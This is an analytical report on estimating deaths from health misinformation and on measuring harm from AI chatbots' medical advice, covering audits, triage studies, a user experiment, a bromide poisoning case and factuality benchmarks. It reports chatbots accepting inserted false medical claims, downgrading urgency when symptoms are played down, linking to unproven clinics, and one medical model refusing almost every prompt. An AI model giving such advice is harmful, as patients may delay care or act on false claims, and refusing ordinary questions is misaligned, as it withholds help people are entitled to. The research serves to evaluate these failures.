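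Patients who choose alternative medicine differ from other patients, and matching can only allow for differences that the registry records. But in this study they tended to be younger, healthier and richer, which should have helped them survive. The prostate cancer result also supports the method. Those patients died no faster than the comparison group. This is what we would expect if the harm comes from missing treatment, since many men with early prostate cancer live a long time without any.

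*Use of Complementary and Alternative Medicine in the Management of Breast Cancer* (Ayoade, Caturegli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the same registry, among 2.16 million women diagnosed with breast cancer, at any stage, between 2011 and 2021. After five years, 85.4% of those who had only conventional treatment were alive, compared with 60.1% of the 273 who had only alternative treatment. After adjustment for age, stage and other factors, the death rate was 3.67 times as high with alternative treatment alone as with conventional treatment alone, and 3.53 times as high with no treatment. The two ratios are too close to tell apart, so women who had only alternative treatment fared about as badly as women who had no treatment.

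Jeitler and Cramer (2026), in *When "CAM" is not CAM*, object that the registry code covers only treatment by people without medical training, so it gives little information about the many patients who use acupuncture or massage alongside chemotherapy. They also point out that the adjustment seems to leave out tumor biology, such as whether the tumor responds to hormones, and that the cancer's stage is missing for a third of the women on alternative treatment alone. These gaps make the exact ratio doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of 25 percentage points, because the benefit of treating early breast cancer is well established.

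The registry does not record why patients refused. Some had presumably read that a diet cures cancer, but others may have feared the side effects, distrusted hospitals or acted on religious belief. The studies establish that the decision to refuse led to deaths, but not that false information led to the decision. The recorded numbers are also small. A difference of 25 percentage points among 273 women is about 69 deaths over 11 years of diagnoses, in a database that covers roughly 70% of new US cancers. The true number is probably higher, because patients often hide alternative treatments from their doctors and some never go to a hospital that reports to the registry.

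### Methanol poisoning in Iran

In the early weeks of the pandemic, a rumor spread in Iran that drinking alcohol prevents or cures COVID-19. Alcohol is illegal there, so people buy it from bootleggers, and some of what they bought was methanol, an industrial alcohol that can blind or kill. In *Double trouble*, Hassanian-Moghaddam, Zamani and colleagues (2020) counted 5,876 hospital admissions for methanol poisoning and 800 deaths between February 23 and May 2, 2020. They wrote that false claims had "seemingly triggered" the outbreak, but said they did not know how many victims had been drinking for pleasure.

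Later writers have been less careful. *The impact of misinformation on the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ferreira Caceres, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) states that misinformation put up to 6,000 people in hospital and killed 800 in the first three months of 2020. The review names no country, but the figures are very close to Iran's totals for methanol poisoning. If they come from Iran, the review attributes every poisoning to the rumor.

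Two studies recorded why patients drank. Mahdavi, Zamani and colleagues (2022), in *A cross-sectional multicenter linkage study of hospital admissions and mortality*, gathered records on 795 adults from 13 poison centers. Of these, 82.1% had drunk for recreation and 3.1% to prevent or cure COVID-19, and the reason was unknown for 11.2%. Estedlal, Mani and colleagues (2021), in *Temperament and character of patients with alcohol toxicity during COVID-19 pandemic*, interviewed 135 patients in Shiraz, and 15% said they had drunk to prevent the disease. If these shares held for all 800 deaths, between 25 and 120 people died because they believed the rumor. The interviews left out patients who were not fully conscious, so the share among those who died could be different.

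The patients in Shiraz were less likely than other residents to have heard the rumor (29% against 49%), but more likely to believe it (18% against 3%). Counting how many people a claim reaches would not have shown this difference in belief.

The rumor could also have killed people who never believed it. Almost three-quarters of the Shiraz patients were drinking no more than before the pandemic, which suggests that the alcohol had become more dangerous. Hassanian-Moghaddam and colleagues cite local news reports that demand for alcohol rose after the rumor and that bootleggers bleached industrial alcohol and sold it as drink to meet it. Accurate advice to clean hands also raised demand. According to *COVID-19 and Alcohol Poisoning*, Iranians bought so much hand sanitizer that it ran short, people turned to ethanol as a disinfectant, and profiteers passed off methanol as ethanol. Nobody has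 worked out how much the rumor and the hand-cleaning advice each contributed to the shortage.

Comparing cases before and after the epidemic began gives an upper limit, because it attributes to the rumor the effects of everything else that changed in those months, including lockdowns, unemployment and anxiety. *An interrupted time series analysis of hospital admissions due to alcohol intoxication* (Hadeiy, Zamani and colleagues, 2022) found that methanol cases at Tehran's main hospital for poisoning rose from 78 in the year before the epidemic to 877 in the year after it began. Some people would have died without the rumor, since an outbreak in 2018 had killed 96. Subtracting those 96 from the usual figure of 800 deaths and attributing all the rest to the rumor gives about 700. The defensible range is therefore about 25 to 700 deaths, and the usual figure is above it.

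### Measles in North America

Measles had become rare in the United States, but by December 3, 2026 the country had 6,943 confirmed cases for the year, the most since 1991 and three times the 2,289 in 2025. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) reports 775 hospitalizations and 12 deaths, up from three deaths in 2025. Parkinson's *Measles Update* (2026) notes that the death count is not final. When the CDC listed nine deaths in late November, state figures suggested at least 14, according to a summary above The Straits Times' *US CDC reports nine measles-related deaths in 2026* (2026). The newspaper labels that summary as AI-generated, so anyone using the figure should check it with the states.

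On November 17 the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status that the United States had held since 2000. Contagion Live's *It's Official* (2026) reports that Mexico and Bolivia lost theirs the same day. Canada had lost its status a year earlier. A country loses this status when measles has spread within it continuously for at least 12 months.

About 97% of the American patients were unvaccinated or had an unknown vaccination status. This figure includes people with no records and babies too young for their first dose, which American doctors normally give at 12 to 15 months. It is therefore not the share of patients whose parents believed a falsehood.

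School records help separate the causes. The CDC's yearly survey of kindergartens found that the share of children with both MMR vaccine doses fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, a drop of 2.7 points. Over the same period, the share with a formal exemption from at least one required vaccine rose from 2.5% to 3.6%. If every additional exemption covered MMR, exemptions would account for 1.1 points, or about two-fifths of the fall. The other three-fifths came from children whose parents had not formally refused any vaccine. Some had missed appointments or lost their paperwork, some had parents who could not take time off work for a clinic visit, and some went to schools that did not enforce the rules.

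Exemptions are also an imperfect measure of false belief. A state that makes the form easier to obtain will get more exemptions even if no parent changes their mind. Distrust is even harder to separate from misinformation. Ferreira Caceres and colleagues cite a systematic review in which parents who refused or hesitated over MMR doubted its safety, but also distrusted health workers and the government. They note that past unequal treatment can create such distrust. A distrustful parent may believe that MMR causes autism, but might have refused the vaccine even without hearing that claim. Some parents without an exemption may also be putting off vaccination because of misinformation they read.

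In the Italian study of Twitter posts, a 10-point rise in anti-vaccine sentiment lowered MMR vaccination by 0.43 points. As a rough estimate, that would be about a sixth of the American fall if the effect were the same in both countries.

Even if we knew exactly how many vaccinations the false claims had prevented, we could not directly convert that number into a share of the cases. In a population with no immunity, each person with measles infects at least 12 others on average, and two doses of vaccine protect about 97% of recipients. An outbreak dies out if each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. Suppose that 95.5% of a community is vaccinated, that false claims lower this rate by 0.8 percentage points, and that the closure of a clinic lowers it by another 0.8.

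| What has happened | Vaccinated | New infections per case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.5% | 0.88 |
| False claims only | 94.7% | 0.98 |
| Clinic closure only | 94.7% | 0.98 |
| Both | 93.9% | 1.07 |

Measles keeps spreading only if the false claims and the closure both occur. If either had been absent, the outbreak would have died out, so we could blame each for nearly all the cases that followed, and the two shares would add up to almost 200%. A statement that misinformation caused half or all of an outbreak means little unless it also specifies what would have stayed the same.

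### The retracted estimate for hydroxychloroquine

In early 2020 many hospitals gave COVID-19 patients hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some doctors and politicians had promoted as a treatment. Large trials later found that it did not save lives. In January 2024 Pradelle and colleagues published *Deaths induced by compassionate use of hydroxychloroquine during the first COVID-19 wave*, which estimated that the drug had killed 16,990 people in six countries. News outlets around the world reported about 17,000 deaths. That August the journal, *Biomedicine & Pharmacotherapy*, retracted the paper.

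For each country, the researchers multiplied the number of patients in hospital by the share who received the drug, the share who died, and the 11% increase in the risk of death that a combined analysis of trials had found. For example, if 60% of 100,000 patients received the drug and 20% died, the estimate is 100,000 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.11, or about 1,300 extra deaths.

The journal said it retracted the paper mainly because the Belgian data were unreliable and the paper had wrongly assumed that all patients received the same drug treatment. The Belgian data hardly affected the total, because Belgium accounted for only 240 of the deaths and the United States for 12,739. The assumption about treatment matters much more, since it affects every country's estimate.

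A careful reader could have doubted the total even before the retraction. The 11% had a confidence interval of 2% to 20%, which alone gives a range of about 3,000 to 31,000 deaths. The largest trial behind it had also used higher doses than hospitals usually gave. Even a correct total would have counted deaths from a drug, not from misinformation, because most of these patients received it before the large trials had reported, when the claim that it might help was unproven but not yet shown to be false. The retraction means that this number should not be used, but it does not show that the drug was harmless. Anyone who finds a striking death toll should check whether the paper has been retracted, then find the input that matters most and see how much the total changes when that input is varied.

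### Where the false claim was the cause

A false claim was most clearly the cause of deaths in South Africa. The country's leaders gave the claim as their reason for turning away free drugs, and the effect of those drugs on survival is well known. Other motives may account for some of the deaths, but the claim probably still caused at least tens of thousands. A false claim also clearly caused the poisoning of Iranians who drank alcohol to ward off COVID-19, though they were a small minority of those poisoned.

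In the other cases a false claim is one cause among several. The rest of the Iranian deaths also depended on prohibition, bootleggers and a shortage that good advice had helped to create. The cancer patients died for lack of treatment, but no one recorded why they refused it. False claims very probably account for part of the fall in measles vaccination, along with missed appointments, weak enforcement and distrust that often predates the claims.

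These cases support the claim that false health information can do serious harm, but the size of the harm depended heavily on who believed it. False beliefs held by a few officials in South Africa did far more damage than the rumor in Iran, which half of the Shiraz residents in the comparison group had heard but very few believed. The people who died in Iran had taken something poisonous, while those who died in the other cases had gone without an effective drug, operation or vaccine.

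## Measuring the harm from medical text written by AI

People made the false claims behind those deaths. Research on medical text from AI systems mostly counts wrong answers. Much less of it observes what readers decide, and the evidence on injuries is mostly individual cases. These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. For example, OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Dangerous Medical Misinformation*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classes the findings of two journal studies as harm that has already happened, although neither study recorded an injury. The entry's explanation is AI-generated.

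Suppose 10,000 people with chest pain ask a chatbot what to do, and all of them should see a doctor that day. The chatbot wrongly tells 500 of them to wait, an error rate of 5%, and 150 of those 500 stay home. Of the 9,500 who get the right answer, 950 stay home anyway. In total, 1,100 people, or 11%, stay home, but only 150 of them were told to wait. If the delay seriously hurts 22 of the 1,100, and the risk is the same whichever answer they got, about three of the 22 are among those told to wait. An accuracy test would measure only the 5% error rate, which isn't enough to work out the other figures.

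### How often the text is wrong

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok) 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

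The publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The raters also looked for missing information and for false balance between scientific and unscientific views. An answer containing only true claims could therefore count as problematic, so 49.6% is not the share of answers that contain a factual error.

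The researchers wrote their questions to push chatbots toward misinformation, as a loaded question like "Which diets cure cancer?" might, so the result also isn't the error rate for ordinary questions. They acknowledge that this approach may have overstated the problem. If a tenth of real questions were as loaded as these, and chatbots gave problematic answers to 5% of the rest, the overall rate would be about 9.5%.

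The audit is more useful for showing which questions are risky. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition. Ranking the chatbots is harder. BMJ Group says 29 of Grok's 50 answers were highly problematic, which would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined, but it also reports no significant difference in quality among the five. The 29 probably includes Grok's "somewhat problematic" answers.

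*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* tested five chatbots on 58 questions of the kind that the public asks about vegetarian and vegan diets. It found the answers broadly useful, but all five chatbots produced some potentially harmful content. A chatbot would be counted here for a single such answer out of 58, so this finding is compatible with a low error rate.

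A chatbot can also repeat other people's errors. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested whether 20 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, would accept false medical claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three sets of text they used: hospital discharge notes into which doctors had inserted one false recommendation, 140 false posts from social media, and invented patient cases. The researchers asked each model to identify anything medically incorrect. Overall, the models accepted the false claim almost a third of the time. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives the rate as 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media posts.

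Eyal Klang, a senior author of the study, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a claim's wording affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between the two rates is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the notes and the posts made different claims. The doctors wrote new recommendations for the notes, while the posts contained rumors already in circulation. Advice to avoid citrus fruit before a laboratory test is harder to recognize as false, in either style, than advice to put garlic in the rectum. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* misses this difference when it describes the gap as the result of putting the same claim in two styles.

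The researchers also ran a fairer comparison, which kept the claim the same and changed only the words around it. Models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, and almost 20 percentage points less often when it added that many people supported it. So wording affects acceptance, but it may not explain all of the 37-point gap between discharge notes and social media.

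The models also differed widely. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none because it refused to answer almost every prompt. These results matter most to hospitals that use AI to summarize records, where a false instruction could pass from a note into the summary. They matter less to patients, few of whom will give a chatbot an altered discharge note. The study did not investigate health outcomes, according to the journal's editorial, which appears in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*.

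Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study of the sources that chatbots cite. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues asked six chatbots whether stem cells help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. Clinics sell stem cell treatments for all three, although none is proven to work. The chatbots gave 5,025 links in response to 540 queries, and 23.4% of them led to businesses that sell treatments. The share was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok.

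An answer can link to a clinic without saying anything false, and it could warn that the clinic's treatment is unproven. Good sources also do not guarantee a good answer. Grok linked to businesses least often, but it gave highly problematic answers more often than expected in the audit by Tiller and colleagues. Gemini gave the fewest highly problematic answers in that audit but linked to businesses fairly often. The two studies asked different questions at different times, so the contrast is only suggestive.

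### Advice on how soon to see a doctor

Errors in triage, the judgment of how urgently someone needs care, are closer to real harm than most errors because a patient can act on the advice directly. In early 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January. They wrote 60 cases and tested each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race or whether someone played down the symptoms, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies, rating them as less urgent than doctors had, and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases.

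Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases. It therefore does not mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. Two of the four cases describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood from a lack of insulin. Each case had 16 versions, and the tool under-triaged 33 of the 64. These were 28 of the 32 asthma versions (88%) and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis versions (16%). A doctor on Fraile Navarro's team also doubted that going straight to an emergency department was the only defensible advice for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler.

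Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 original cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the format of the test. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergencies.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with questions forbidden | 17% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% |
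| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |

In free text, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar at once, be seen that day, and go to an emergency department if the reading was high or they could not take one. The four-point scale had no level for this advice between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now", and the graders, which were language models, often chose the less urgent one. Much of the apparent danger in the bottom row therefore comes from forcing conditional advice onto the scale.

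Another result from Ramaswamy and colleagues may matter more for real conversations, because patients and their relatives often play down symptoms. When someone in the case did this, ChatGPT Health tended to give less urgent advice, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. An odds ratio of that size would raise a 5% chance of advice that is not urgent enough to 38%.

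In psychiatry, the errors were mostly in the opposite direction. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used 112 written cases, a quarter of them emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Of all their errors, 97.1% overstated the urgency. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more.

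Emergencies are much rarer in real life than in this test, which changes the balance between the two kinds of error. Suppose 2,000 people describe a mental health problem and 20 of them need immediate care. At the rates in the study, a chatbot would miss about one of the emergencies and give at least 940 of the other 1,980 people advice that was too urgent. Some of these people would take up appointments that others need, and some might learn to ignore the advice.

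The 5.5% is probably lower than the rate in ordinary use. A language model wrote the patients' messages, which had a median length of 564 words and included every fact needed for the decision. Few people in a crisis write such long, complete messages. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so their confidence didn't help identify the errors.

### What people decide after reading the answer

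None of these triage studies involved members of the public, so they measure the quality of the advice but not the decisions that follow. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), ran a randomized experiment with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read a scenario, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They then chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed beforehand on the right answers for all ten scenarios.

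The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

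The control group chose a course of action about as well as the chatbot users did, and was better at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if 34% of chatbot users named one, about 48% of the control group did.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Some participants left out important symptoms, and 16 of 30 sampled conversations began with only part of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

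Even more was lost afterward, as 69% of conversations mentioned a relevant condition but only about 34% of final answers did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. A reader who sees one right suggestion beside two wrong ones may be unable to tell which is right.

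Popularity may not help people find an accurate chatbot either. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) evaluated 1,500 custom medical chatbots from OpenAI's store and found that 25% to 30% had low factual accuracy. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations or reviews. But the researchers gave each chatbot only one clinical question, repeated five times, which is too little to measure its accuracy well. Such noisy scores could hide a real correlation.

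A test of the text alone will miss most of the problems that Bean and colleagues found. They also gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. Replacing the participants with language models that played patients did not solve this, because the simulated patients did better than real people and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. According to research that Bean and colleagues cite, physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that does well alone.

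Participants in the experiment may not have behaved like real patients, because they received £2.25 to imagine being ill. Someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to describe it well. Participants also had to describe symptoms they had only read about, so they may have left out more than a patient would.

### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt, or sodium chloride, was bad for him. He consulted ChatGPT and read there that chloride could be swapped for bromide, so he ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 230 times the upper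 limit of the normal range, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

This case shows that a chatbot's answer can lead to a decision that puts someone in hospital. The blood test leaves little doubt about what made him ill, but it is less clear that the chatbot said anything false. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, who published the case in 2025, did not have a record of his conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They thought the answer had probably concerned another use, such as cleaning. If so, the statement about bromide may have been true in context and wrong only when applied to food.

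We also can't know what he would have done without ChatGPT. He had already decided to remove chloride from his diet. He might have found another dangerous substitute, or found nothing and gone back to salt.

A single case report is almost no evidence of how common such injuries are. A case appears in a journal only if the patient reaches a hospital and mentions the chatbot, and a doctor finds the case unusual enough to write up. One report could represent a single injury if doctors publish every case, or about a thousand if they publish one in a thousand.

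Published cases are also likely to be unusual. Bromide poisoning is so rare that doctors will ask where the bromide came from. But if a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is indigestion and he then has a heart attack, he looks like any other patient who came in late. To estimate how often this happens, hospitals would have to routinely ask patients whether they had consulted a chatbot, obtain the conversations, and compare the patients who had used one with similar people who had not.

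### Which models the studies used, and how newer ones do

| Study | Systems | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok, in February 2025 | Quality of answers |
| Omar and colleagues | 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 | Acceptance of false claims |
| Snyder and colleagues | Llama, Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and Grok | Sources cited |
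| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, in early 2026 | Advice on urgency |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 15 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Advice on urgency |
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, in August to October 2024 | People's decisions |
| Eichenberger and colleagues | Probably GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | One injury |

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and at least some of the old errors have gone. In October 2026 Illingworth put the question about salt to four chatbots, and none repeated the mistake about bromide. He found that the remaining problem was information missing from the answers.

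The results on urgency are mixed. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of four families. Overall accuracy rose by 25.0 percentage points for Gemini Pro but fell by 5.4 for Claude Sonnet. Recognition of emergencies changed by at most 7.1 points, or two cases, since each model was tested on only 28 emergencies. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (Ying, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions about a wrist injury. It found that their answers were still not transparent or readable enough, though neither failing is a factual error.

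It is uncertain whether better models lead to better decisions. Working alone, GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of the scenarios, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure by only about five points. Larger gains would have to come from models asking about missing symptoms and making their main conclusion hard to overlook. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of newer models' free-text answers included a direct question to the patient, but the answers get no credit for this in a test that ends after one message.

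### What people would have used instead

Chatbots may do good even if they make many errors, because the alternative could be a worse source or no advice at all. Someone who can't afford a doctor, or who is worried in the middle of the night, might otherwise turn to a forum or wait. A chatbot that recognizes about 94% of psychiatric emergencies could be a large improvement for a person who would otherwise have told nobody. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not suggest that people give up AI health tools, according to Mount Sinai. Marvin Kopka, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, told Live Science that chatbots are probably helpful in many situations but may be harmful in others, and that people without expertise cannot judge which answers are correct.

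The net effect depends on which source of advice the chatbot replaces. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, a forum 60% and a doctor 95%. People who switch from the forum gain 20 percentage points in accuracy, and people who switch from the doctor lose 15. The chatbot then makes advice less accurate on average if more than 57% of those who switch would otherwise have seen a doctor. Nobody has measured that share. The KFF poll found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health did not then consult a provider, but it did not measure how many of them would have consulted one without AI.

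The experiment by Bean and colleagues offers the most direct comparison between chatbots and other sources. People with a chatbot were worse at naming conditions than a control group using their usual methods, and no better at deciding what to do. However, with 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference in decisions is about 6 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit or harm of a few points. The models were from 2024. The experiment also does not show what chatbots do for people who have no other source, because everyone in the control group could search the internet.

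Chatbots also depend partly on the sources they replace. Snyder and colleagues found that 17.3% of the links to businesses went to clinics offering a behavioral therapy for autism that none of the questions had mentioned. They believe these clinics had written pages about stem cells to attract search traffic. A parent who used a search engine instead might well have found the same pages.

Even if chatbots do more good than harm overall, anyone choosing between them, such as a hospital deciding which to offer its patients, still needs to know which makes the fewest dangerous errors. Comparing chatbots with internet search does not show this.

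## What general factuality benchmarks measure

A hospital choosing a chatbot can already consult public rankings of how often language models get facts right. These rankings come from general benchmarks, which include some health questions but mostly cover subjects such as history, sport, law and software. The benchmarks differ in what the model has to write, what graders compare it with, and how much a wrong answer lowers the score, so two factuality benchmarks may reward different behavior.

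### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a widespread false belief. The questions fall into 38 categories, including health, and one health question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. GPT-3, a leading model at the time, answered that it can help. A model trained to imitate web text also learns the mistakes in it, so Lin and colleagues expected better imitators to repeat more of them. In their tests, the largest models were generally the least truthful.

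Human graders marked an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. To detect this, the graders also marked whether each answer was informative. With its best prompt, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%.

TruthfulQA is no longer much use for comparing new models. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that TruthfulQA's questions now appear in training data and that some of its reference answers are wrong.

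### Long answers split into facts

Most useful answers contain many claims, some true and some false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies of 183 people and split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Annotators then checked every fact against English Wikipedia. The score for one biography is:

score = facts that Wikipedia supports / all facts in the biography

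A model's FActScore is its average score over the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, with about 35 facts per biography, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Irrelevant facts lower the score as much as unsupported ones do. With irrelevant facts excluded, ChatGPT would have scored about 65%.

The FActScore formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source never contradicts itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, makes the same assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet the assumptions, and they warn against using the method on nuanced or debatable claims.

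FActScore measures precision but not recall. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. They also found that models made more errors later in a biography, which a benchmark of short answers would miss.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, came out in 2024 and replaces Wikipedia with web search. A language model splits an answer into facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and discards any that are irrelevant to the question. It then runs Google searches on the rest and labels each fact as supported or not supported by the results. The scoring rule, called F1@K, takes length into account. For an answer with S supported and N unsupported facts:

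precision = S / (S + N)

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where K is the number of supported facts that the researchers think a good answer should contain. *FactAlign* (2024), which used this procedure to evaluate models trained for accuracy, set K at 100 and prompted the models to give as many details and examples as possible. At that setting, an answer with 80 supported and 20 unsupported facts scores 0.80, while an answer with only 20 facts, all supported, scores 0.33. Recall depends on how many supported facts an answer contains, not on which ones, so two facts about a drug's history count for more than one warning about its dangers.

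### Short questions with one answer

Grading is much easier if the model only has to supply one fact. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Two people had to reach that answer independently, and at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models had to be wrong.

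A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the tested model answered correctly and the percentage it answered correctly among those it attempted. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score in 2024, at 44.8. It answered 42.7% of all questions correctly, and 47.0% of those it attempted.

This rule still rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues note that a model scoring below 50% gains by answering whenever it is at least 50% sure. They suggest instead giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −p for a wrong one, where the user chooses p. If p is 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, and none of the models they tested achieved this.

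Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, after finding incorrect reference answers, conflicting sources and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also set an accepted range for numerical answers. For example, if the reference answer is 8,282 volunteers, any number from 8,199 to 8,365 counts as correct.

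The benchmark's graders are instructed to ignore everything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference answer. This is sensible for trivia, but in a medical reply the extra text may be the dangerous part. Models with search tools get nearly all the questions right, so the benchmark is useful only for measuring what a model remembers.

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, each by itself and as part of a longer request. The models often answered the same question differently in the two settings. For example, a model may give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his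 life.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Each of the 1,719 tasks in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. The documents are up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 words. Language models acting as judges pass an answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support. They also fail answers that do not properly address the request, because a vague answer could otherwise pass easily.

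This design measures whether an answer matches the document, even if the document is wrong. Suppose the document is a 1996 leaflet that gives the old diabetes threshold of 7.8 mmol/L. An answer that repeats 7.8 passes, and one that gives today's threshold of 7.0 fails. This rule suits a tool that summarizes patient records, but a patient asking about a blood test needs the current threshold.

Some of the documents are medical, including a study of pregnancy outcomes in women over 40. But Jacovi and colleagues removed requests that required expert knowledge, so the benchmark does not test medical judgment.

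### A penalty for wrong guesses

AA-Omniscience tests what models remember and whether they admit to not knowing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used GPT-5 to write 6,000 short questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in six domains, one of which is health. The instructions tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. If c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, then:

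Omniscience Index = 100(c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get fully right.

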